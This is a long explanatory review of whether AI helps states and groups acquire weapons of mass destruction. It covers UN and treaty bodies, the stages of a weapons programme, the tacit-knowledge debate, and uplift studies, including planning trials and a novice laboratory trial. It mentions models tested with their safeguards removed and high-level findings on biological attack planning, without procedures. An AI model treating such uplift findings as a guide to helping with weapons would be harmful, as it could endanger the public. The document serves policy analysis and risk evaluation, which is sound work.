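# AI and the spread of weapons to states and non-state actors: claims, evidence and responses in international security bodies

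## The claim that AI could help states and groups get weapons

Since 2023 governments have warned the United Nations, and the bodies that oversee the main weapons treaties, that artificial intelligence (AI) could help states, terrorist groups and individuals to acquire weapons. The UN Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security, held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, chaired it because Britain held the Council's monthly presidency. According to the official record, *9381st meeting* (2023), he told members that AI could aid "the reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction" by states and by non-state actors, meaning people or groups who act without a state's lawful authority. He then said that AI "could also help us stop proliferation", the spread of such weapons to those who do not yet have them.

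The British government's transcript of the speech, Cleverly's *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, has only the same two sentences on the subject and does not explain how AI would help. Barbara Woodward, Britain's ambassador to the UN, gave a little more detail in the concept note she circulated beforehand. Woodward (2023), in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, described risks ranging from biosecurity, cyberattacks and disinformation to the design of weapons of mass destruction, and linked them to new capabilities made possible by the most recent advances in AI. She also expected AI to help monitor sanctions, enforce non-proliferation rules and check suspicious cases faster.

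Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) shortened Cleverly's warning to say that AI could aid states and non-state actors "in a quest for weapons". Outlets such as Global News in Canada ran the same sentence, which omitted the words "of mass destruction" and the remark about stopping proliferation.

The missing words matter because "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) has a fairly settled meaning, which covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. The wording dates from 1948, when the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments listed those four kinds and added any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) reproduces the text. The commission needed to mark off the weapons that lay outside its own job, although Zaleski (2011),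 in *New types and systems of WMD*, finds it odd that the definition came from a body for conventional arms. Under this definition, a shell filled with nerve agent is a WMD, and so is a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material, but a truck bomb is not, even if it kills hundreds of people.

Without the qualifier, "weapons" also includes truck bombs, armed drones and the malicious software that attackers use to break into computers. Someone who asks a chatbot about home-made explosives therefore fits the Reuters wording but not Cleverly's. Attackers use explosives far more often than nerve agents or pathogens, so cases that fit the broader claim are easier to find, but they may provide no evidence for the narrower one.

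### Four claims that debates run together

Even with the weapons pinned down, "AI could help" can mean several things:

- AI helps a newcomer make a weapon that already exists.
- AI helps experts, or a state with a weapons programme, make a worse weapon or make one faster.
- AI helps someone hide a weapons programme, or helps others to detect it.
- AI is itself part of a weapon, or of the system that decides when to fire it.

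The claim about newcomers is the familiar one that a chatbot could help a terrorist get a weapon. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of what such a model can tell a beginner is already on the internet, so the relevant measure is uplift, the increase in what a person or group can do with AI over what they could do with the tools they already had. If 40 out of 100 beginners finish a laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 50 out of another 100 finish it with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is ten percentage points.

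*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that began with the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, defines uplift studies as comparisons of this kind. It gives a reason to expect some uplift, which is that a model can gather scattered information and fit it to the user's problem faster than the user could with searches alone. It also reports that some experts are doubtful because they think equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures would still stop most novices.

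The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion as the safety report. The forty-member panel writes that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but it lists the actual extent of this risk among the questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The agreement between the two reviews is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel.

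Experts already have most of the knowledge that a beginner lacks, but AI could help them work faster or make a weapon that nobody has made before. The relevant software for them is often a design tool rather than a chatbot. Design tools are specialised AI models that propose molecules, proteins or genomes with chosen properties. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, for example, proposes new proteins. Developers have begun to put chat interfaces on design software, which blurs the line between the two kinds of tool, but nobody has measured well how much this helps people without training.

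Bengio and colleagues report that it is still disputed whether AI mainly helps novices or people with existing expertise. If novices gain most, the number of possible attackers grows, but their weapons are about as harmful as existing ones. There may be few new attackers if experts gain most, but each attacker could do more damage or develop a weapon sooner. The two cases also need different safeguards, since a chatbot that refuses to teach a beginner does not stop a trained chemist from running a design tool on a private computer.

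States, like experts, hardly need a chatbot to explain the basics, because a government that wants a weapon can hire scientists and build laboratories. AI may still save them time. Outsiders have very little evidence about this because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, data on how states use AI is often classified. The absence of public cases is therefore only weak evidence about whether AI is helping states get weapons.

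AI could help people hide the spread of weapons as well as detect it, but Cleverly mentioned only detection. An inspector could use AI to compare satellite images with customs records and identify a factory that buys more of some chemical than its products require. A smuggler could use a language model to write convincing paperwork for a front company. It is hard to say in general whether AI would help inspectors or smugglers more. Inspectors may have an advantage where they have years of declarations to train a model on, but not where a state declares nothing.

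The use of AI in weapons is a separate subject, with its own diplomatic talks. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. The two subjects are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. When Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, briefed the Council at the same meeting in July 2023, he called on states to prevent the proliferation of AI-enabled weapon systems, meaning the spread of the AI weapons themselves. The phrase "AI and nuclear weapons" is also ambiguous. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter each on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but its nuclear chapter is about AI in command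 and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders, rather than about AI helping anyone build a bomb.

This section covers how AI could help newcomers, experts and states acquire or develop weapons, and how it could help hide or detect weapons programmes. It covers autonomous weapons and AI in military command only where debates mix them with acquisition, as they often do.

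### Why the same tools are hard to fence off

Nearly all the AI in these claims is civilian. It is also dual-use, a term for knowledge, materials or tools that have both peaceful and hostile uses. Chlorine, for example, makes drinking water safe, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council in 2023 that an AI system that helps people understand biology may also help them create biological weapons.

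AI models are harder to track than chlorine cylinders because they are files, and some of them are public. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Examples are Meta's Llama models and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The United Nations panel says such models have benefits, including cheaper tools for farming and medicine in poorer countries, but notes that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards.

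Bruun and colleagues observe that the UN keeps the governance of military AI clearly apart from that of civilian AI. The acquisition claim fits this division poorly because it concerns the use of tools that ordinarily count as civilian, such as chatbots and protein design tools, to get weapons. The scientific panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, yet it wrote about bioengineered agents.

### The bodies involved

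Cleverly's phrase about state and non-state actors covers two areas of law. The treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons mainly restrain governments. The central text on non-state actors is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which forbids states to support non-state actors who seek these weapons, and requires every state to pass and enforce laws against such attempts and to control the materials. It defines a non-state actor broadly, as any individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority in the activity concerned. This includes a terrorist organisation, but also a scientist at a government laboratory who sells weapons know-how on the side.

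Resolution 1540 binds countries that never joined the treaties. Chatham House explains that the Security Council declared proliferation a threat to international peace and security, which allowed it to set binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* points to a precedent from 2001, when the Council used the same approach to require counter-terrorism laws of every country. The resolution's limits matter for the wider claim about "weapons", because it does not name radiological weapons and covers drones only as means of delivery specially designed to carry a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

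Several bodies and groups besides the Council are involved, and their powers vary widely. In the table, a "state party" is a country bound by the relevant treaty.

| Body | What it covers | Can it bind states? | Can it inspect? | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Threats to international peace and security | Yes, all UN members | No standing inspectors, but it can order inspections, as in Iraq after 1991 | Nine of fifteen votes, with no veto from the five permanent members |
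| 1540 Committee | How states carry out resolution 1540 | No | No; it reviews states' reports and visits by invitation | Consensus of the Council's fifteen members |
| General Assembly | Anything within the UN Charter | No; its resolutions on security are recommendations | No | Majority vote, two-thirds on important questions |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological and toxin weapons | Yes, states parties | No; a state party can take a complaint to the Security Council | Consensus in practice |
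| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Chemical weapons, under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, the convention binds states parties | Yes, at declared sites, and elsewhere if a state party demands a challenge inspection | Seeks consensus; can vote by two-thirds on matters of substance |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Spread of nuclear weapons; peaceful use of nuclear material | Yes, the treaty and safeguards agreements bind those who join | Yes, the IAEA inspects under safeguards agreements | Treaty reviews by consensus in practice; the IAEA's board can vote |
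| Export control groups, such as the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Shared lists of sensitive goods and technology | No; members apply the lists through national law | No | Consensus of members |
| AI summits (Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi) | Risks and benefits of advanced AI | No; declarations are voluntary | No | Each government chooses whether to sign |

Of these bodies, only the OPCW and the IAEA have their own inspectors, who look for chemicals, nuclear material and the plants that handle them. Neither body has a routine for examining AI models. Much of the worry about AI concerns biological weapons, and the treaty that bans them has no inspectors.

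Several of these bodies work by consensus, meaning they adopt a decision only if no state objects. This is slightly looser than unanimity, because a state that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. Since any state can block a text by objecting, negotiators tend to trim drafts to what the most reluctant government will accept. In the Security Council, only the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) have a veto.

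Bruun and colleagues describe two sets of talks on military AI that show how much the consensus rule matters. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Under the consensus rule, any one of the five opponents, which included the United States and Russia, could have blocked it. The expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva works by consensus. Its members have agreed that the laws of war apply to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, but in 2025, after more than ten years of discussions, they were still arguing over whether the description of these weapons should include the word "lethal".

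The Assembly adopted its resolution by majority vote, but the resolution is not binding, and any rule on military AI would need the cooperation of two of the states that voted against it. Governments defend consensus because a state that chose not to block a rule is more likely to follow it. Consensus has a serious drawback in the Biological Weapons Convention, where any state party could in practice block the creation of an inspectorate.

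## What AI could add at each step towards a weapon

Someone who wants to build and use a weapon has to choose an aim, make a plan, obtain materials, produce the agent or device, prepare it for use, deliver it, and stay hidden throughout. AI could help with some of these tasks much more than others. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, groups the steps towards a biological weapon into a planning and design phase and a physical execution phase. AI contributes directly to planning and design, but it affects physical execution only through the people it advises and the machines it controls.

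| Step | What AI might supply | What the attacker still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an aim | Background on past attacks and types of weapon | A motive, and people willing to kill |
| Planning | Explanations of published science, a list of tasks, criticism of a draft plan | The judgement to notice bad advice |
| Obtaining materials | Help with research and paperwork | The material, the money and a willing supplier |
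| Production | Troubleshooting, new designs, control of automated equipment | A site, working equipment and practised hands |
| Preparation for use | Advice on engineering problems | Tests that show whether the product works |
| Delivery | Help with logistics | Access to the target, and someone to take the risk |
| Avoiding detection | Cover stories, advice on what attracts attention | Silence from everyone involved |

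AI's help is easiest to see in planning, because much of planning consists of finding and understanding published information. OpenAI identified this kind of help as a key risk when it tested GPT-4 in 2023, but Reinhold and colleagues add that the testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that limit is now mostly of historical interest.

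An attacker with a good plan still needs the means to carry it out. In February 2024 a network of science academies held a trial meeting of scientific advisers for the Biological Weapons Convention. According to InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), the participants stressed that AI tools produce digital outputs, and that making a physical substance takes laboratories, equipment and skilled staff. The gap between plan and weapon is widest for a nuclear bomb, which needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

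AI comes closest to the physical work during production. Bengio and colleagues report that models can advise a user in real time through video and audio. They also report that AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, can operate laboratory equipment and run repeated rounds of designing and testing proteins. Many of the designs fail in testing, but the process is still faster than designing by hand.

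Automation may change which skills people need, but it doesn't remove the need for skill. The InterAcademy Partnership participants pointed out that a laboratory robot needs someone who can program and maintain it. An attacker might get round this by ordering experiments remotely from an automated "cloud laboratory", though the company running it could refuse the order. The US Department of Homeland Security has warned that such laboratories could allow stealthy work on weapon components, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024).

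A dangerous agent also needs further work before it becomes a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks most assessments of AI stop too early. Her paper *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that each later stage requires different skills and gives the agent another chance to spoil. The American and Soviet programmes both had agents that failed partway through. A model can suggest why an agent failed, but someone has to test the suggestion, which takes time and may attract attention.

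### A novice, a group and a state

A lone novice has the most to learn from a chatbot but is the least able to use what it teaches. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that people with no background in biology might find the learning curve too steep to overcome. A civilian biologist would start with much more of the necessary knowledge, and a former weapons scientist with even more.

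An expert recruited to help with a weapon could inform on the plan, a risk that a novice working alone avoids. A chatbot could provide some of the expert's advice without that risk, although a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious questions. It cannot do so when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what a rich and determined group managed without AI. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Bleek relies largely on interviews that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues conducted with former insiders, some in prison, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012).

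Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but it appears to have harmed nobody, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek's best guess is that the cult never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. Even with one, he argues, it would have struggled to grow the bacteria, and its crude methods of production and release would have made few people ill.

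A chatbot could probably have corrected some of these mistakes, but only if the cult had listened. The cult sprayed its supposed toxin even after it had no effect on mice. Bleek attributes Aum's failure about equally to this sort of bungling and to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be less inept. Good advice would help such a group more than it would have helped Aum.

Secrecy also slowed the cult's work. After police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult dismantled its chemical and biological facilities because it expected a raid. The police missed a much better chance to discover this work in 1993, when neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's best-known attack two years later.

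In that attack, on 20 March 1995, the cult released the chemical nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. It killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016) in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the interviews with cult members. In *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, he says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe.

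If Danzig is right, written advice from a chatbot may help more with chemical weapons than with biological ones. Yet Bengio and colleagues note that developers have paid less attention to testing for chemical risks than for biological risks.

Aum is weak evidence about what other groups would do. Bleek counts only one other known case in which a non-state actor tried to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded from its failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

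The Soviet Union had far more people and money and did produce biological weapons, but it took years. One Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that production there took five years. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Even after that, adapting the method to the new plant took three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

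Experts in civilian biology also needed years to learn weapons work. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the Soviet facility Vector recruited leading virologists in the 1970s, and that they took about five years to acquire weapons skills even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. Former members of the American programme, which started with no weapons experience, told her that they had needed about two decades.

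A lack of skill delayed the programmes in these two countries but did not make them fail, so AI could help a similar programme mainly by saving time. It might help especially with the effects of secrecy. Covert programmes tend to keep their scientists apart, so the scientists can't ask colleagues for help, but they could ask a model on the programme's own computers. Inspectors and spies would also have less time to find a faster programme.

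Other states had problems that better advice would not have solved. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and that South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its biological weapons facilities. Libya bought centrifuges for enriching uranium and left them in their crates because nobody knew how to use them. A chatbot might have explained how to use them, but Libya also lacked the industry to make the missing parts.

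A state that can make a biological weapon may not want to use it. The Soviet programme never deployed its weapons operationally, as War on the Rocks points out. CNAS (2024) considers large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise.

### How the steps multiply

A rough calculation shows how help with one step changes the chance of completing the whole path. Suppose a group has to get through five steps, and give each an invented chance of success: 0.9 for choosing an aim, 0.5 for planning, 0.2 for obtaining materials, 0.2 for production, and 0.5 for preparing and delivering the weapon. Each figure already allows for the chance that the police step in. The chance of completing all five is:

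0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.009, or 0.9%

If a chatbot raises the chance of success at the planning step from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall chance rises to 1.62%. If AI also doubles the chance at the production step, from 0.2 to 0.4, the overall chance rises to 3.24%. The group is then 3.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start, but about 97 attempts in 100 still fail.

AI help is worth most at the steps where people usually fail. Perfect advice on choosing an aim would raise the overall chance of success by only a ninth, because that step already succeeds nine times in ten. Perfect help with production would multiply the overall chance by five. If any step has no chance of success, the whole attempt will fail however much AI helps with the other steps, so a group with no way of getting enriched uranium or plutonium gains nothing from a better bomb design.

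The danger to the public also depends on how many people try. With one serious attempt every twenty years, raising the success rate from 0.9% to 3.24% shortens the average time between successful attacks from about 2,200 years to about 620. With ten attempts a year, the same increase shortens it from about eleven years to about three. AI could also increase the number of attempts by making success seem possible to people who would otherwise have given up.

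*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, makes this kind of calculation using estimates based on past cases, surveys and expert interviews. It covers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. In its scenario, AI becomes good enough to coach people in both laboratory work and attack planning. To meet the laboratory standard, AI would have to enable an extra ten in every hundred science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

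Righetti estimates that the chance of such an epidemic would then rise nearly sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1% a year. Although this adds less than one percentage point, it matters a great deal because an epidemic could kill millions of people. The expected number of deaths rises from about 2,000 a year to 14,000, averaged over many years, most of which would have no such epidemic.

These figures are very uncertain. The 90% range for the higher estimate runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, so its lower end is the same as the central estimate without AI. A panel of six subject experts and five experienced forecasters gave somewhat lower figures, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The estimates also depend heavily on how many capable people would want to do it. Righetti assumes that fewer than one in a million would try in a given year, and there is very little evidence to check this against.

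Multiplying the chances of success at each step can underestimate the overall chance, because it assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. A competent group will tend to do well at all of them. If groups pass each of two steps half the time on average, multiplying gives a 25% chance of passing both. But if half the groups are competent and have a 90% chance at each step, while the other half have a 10% chance, the average chance of passing both is 41%.

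Attackers can also try again. A group with a 0.2 chance of completing a step on each try has a 0.67 chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. Aum's tries were far from independent, since it failed repeatedly over about three years, probably because the same fault spoiled every batch. Troubleshooting might therefore help a persistent group more than a first-time one, because it could find a fault that repetition would not. A group stuck on one path can also switch to another, as Aum did when it turned to sarin.

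### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How much AI could raise the chance of successful production depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interview with Hear This Idea describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one step in growing a virus. He could do it by the end of the year, but not after he went home to Belgium, where his colleagues suspected that the water was different.

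Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI would leave most of this problem in place. A user without basic skills cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and even correct advice needs adapting to local equipment and conditions. She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a set of tips that someone could write down, because some of it is personal habit that the expert isn't aware of, and some exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up.

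Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, who has also studied the practical side of laboratory work, is similarly doubtful. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, she writes that AI could become a concern for biological weapons but that this possibility "remains distant". She also observes that AI systems work with data that people can quantify or codify, which excludes the tacit knowledge involved in weapons work. She is discussing the use of AI to detect weapons programmes, so this point supports doubts about AI coaching only indirectly.

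The most direct challenge to the weight that safety assessments give tacit knowledge is *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND. Brent and McKelvey think that this weight is too great and that words can convey most of what a determined person needs. Their main example is a Norwegian extremist who, without formal training, carried out complex chemical work to make explosives for an attack in 2011. They also held long conversations with three AI models from 2024 and concluded that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

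Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. The Norwegian, Anders Behring Breivik, also wrote in favour of using anthrax, but Bleek notes that there is no sign he obtained it or could have produced it. He succeeded with chemistry, where Danzig thinks a recipe helps most. Brent and McKelvey judged what the models wrote in the conversations about poliovirus, but did not watch beginners try to follow it.

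Their argument has become stronger as models have improved. Bengio and colleagues report that AI can now provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, and that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts in a test of troubleshooting virology procedures. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also expects language models to substitute for some skills that used to take decades of experience. When an interviewer asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about a machine that could look at a dish and tell whether the cells in it were healthy, she doubted that it was possible. Models can now give advice over live video, so researchers can test whether she was right.

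The historical cases are harder to interpret than either side suggests. At Stepnogorsk, written protocols failed and visiting experts succeeded, but the record doesn't show whether the experts mostly answered questions or mostly demonstrated techniques by hand. A good AI coach might have answered the questions, but it probably could not have replaced the demonstrations.

One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own stories is ambiguous in the same way. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire that Western scientists thought were too good to be true. A Soviet scientist later visited a British laboratory and showed the team there the trick of greasing a thread with oil from human skin rather than animal fat. A chatbot could explain that in one sentence, but the British team, who had watched him do it, still needed about a year to get the same results.

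Watching people work would provide better evidence. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, beginners using the best models should keep failing in the laboratory even when their instructions are correct, and laboratories should still need a method's inventors to visit and help make it work. If Brent and McKelvey are right, AI should greatly improve beginners' performance on difficult but harmless procedures. Their view would also gain support if an automated laboratory reproduced an unfamiliar method from written instructions alone. High scores on written tests would add little evidence, because the dispute is about what people can do once they have correct instructions.

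Success at a single procedure would not show whether anyone could carry out all the stages together. For this reason, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe how working scientists use AI and what goes wrong. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which found little evidence for the popular fears at the time, likewise calls for studies of the whole chain, from materials and skills to facilities. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) say tacit knowledge is one reason AI's effect on biology is hard to measure. Researchers cannot lawfully test whether people can make a real weapon, so they test them on harmless procedures that resemble parts of the process.

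## Tests of whether chatbots help people do biological work

Researchers have three main ways to test how useful language models are for biology. They give the models exam questions and compare the scores with those of human experts. They ask people to plan a biological project, with and without a chatbot. They put beginners in a laboratory, give only some of them a chatbot, and count how many complete a set of harmless tasks.

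An exam score measures how well a model answers questions, but not whether a beginner could use the answers at a laboratory bench. A planning exercise can measure uplift, because it compares people who have a chatbot with people who don't. But graders mark only the written plan, so nobody finds out whether it would work. A laboratory trial measures what people can do, though only with the tasks and models the researchers chose. It also takes so long that developers have usually released newer models before the results come out.

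### Exam questions

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Its questions describe a problem in a virology laboratory, often with a photograph, and ask which of several statements about it are correct. Guessing rarely works because more than one statement can be correct. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

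Scores from different reports are not always comparable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the AI model Beam, uses only the 107 questions that need no images, out of the test's 279. Experts scored 21.1% on those. The report places Beam among the highest-scoring models, but cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse rather than the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. The questions also leave out explicitly hazardous material.

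The exam probably makes the models look better against experts than they would in a laboratory, where virologists could look at the sample again, ask a colleague or repeat the experiment. The exam allows none of this, so an expert's score of 22% does not mean that virologists get four out of five laboratory problems wrong.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices questions from eight exams. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people who could program did longer computing tasks. Novices with chatbots were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four exams that had expert scores.

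Despite this, the novices with chatbots did worse than the chatbots alone, so they must sometimes have rejected or spoiled a correct answer. The large uplift is less surprising than it first appears, because someone taking an exam can paste in a question that an expert has already written and copy out the answer, while a beginner whose cells are dying has to work out what to ask.

### Planning exercises

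The early planning studies found that chatbots helped little. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which teams of three played attackers and had up to seven weeks to plan an attack for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had a chatbot, another had a different chatbot, and the others had only the internet. According to RAND's summary, the chatbots did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

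Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because the exercise tested only planning. Walsh counted 15 teams, of which only four had access to each chatbot, so the exercise could also have missed a fairly large benefit. The teams used public models, which refused some of their questions.

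OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* also came out in January 2024 and used a larger group, made up of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each person wrote answers to five tasks, which ranged from choosing an idea to releasing an agent. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten.

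GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant, so both could easily have arisen by chance. OpenAI called the result a mild uplift at most.

Experts may have gained more because expertise helps people use a chatbot, or because they had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. The study did not test these explanations separately. OpenAI also advised against comparing the two groups, because the students were older and more experienced than it had intended.

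Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's participants had at most five hours and used GPT-4 without web browsing or other tools, while a current model can search the literature and run calculations by itself.

Later planning trials found clearer differences. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's safety tests, described a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%.

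Anthropic expressed this as an uplift of about 2.5 times. That ratio compares participants' marks, not their chances of obtaining a weapon, and a plan can earn marks for nine good steps and still fail at the tenth. The ratio also depends heavily on the starting point. If the internet group had scored 60%, the same gain of 38 percentage points would have been an uplift of only 1.6 times.

In 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists with doctorates. In a virology planning task, those with the model earned 64% of the marks, against 37% for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The trials since 2024 used different tasks and marking schemes, so their scores cannot be compared directly, but together they are good evidence that chatbots give at least some help with planning.

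### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which tested models from the middle of 2025. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A computer program randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

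The chatbot group could choose among the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the automatic filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the filters cannot explain a lack of uplift. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers split them into groups.

The participants had five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
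- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring the amount of a particular RNA.

The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the "core sequence". Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its published genetic sequence, although the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate so that nobody learned to make anything dangerous.

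Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find suitable materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a chatbot. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the whole core sequence as their main measure, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

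| Task | Completed with chatbots (of 77) | Completed with internet only (of 76) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing human cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
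| Measuring RNA | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| Whole core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

A 95% interval is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval in the table includes zero, so none of these differences is clear evidence that chatbots helped or hindered.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the chatbot group completed it, against 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. The chatbot group also finished about six days sooner. However, the researchers compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that a difference will look significant by chance.

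After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the chatbot group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who starts a task early and gets far into it is counted at every step along the way.

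Taken together, the results suggest that the chatbots helped a little, mostly with getting started and with growing cells.

### What a null result can rule out

A null result means that a study found no statistically significant difference. The treatment may have no effect, or the study may be too small to detect one. Size was a serious problem in this trial because far fewer people completed the core sequence than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to complete it. In a separate survey, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had predicted 12% and 27%.

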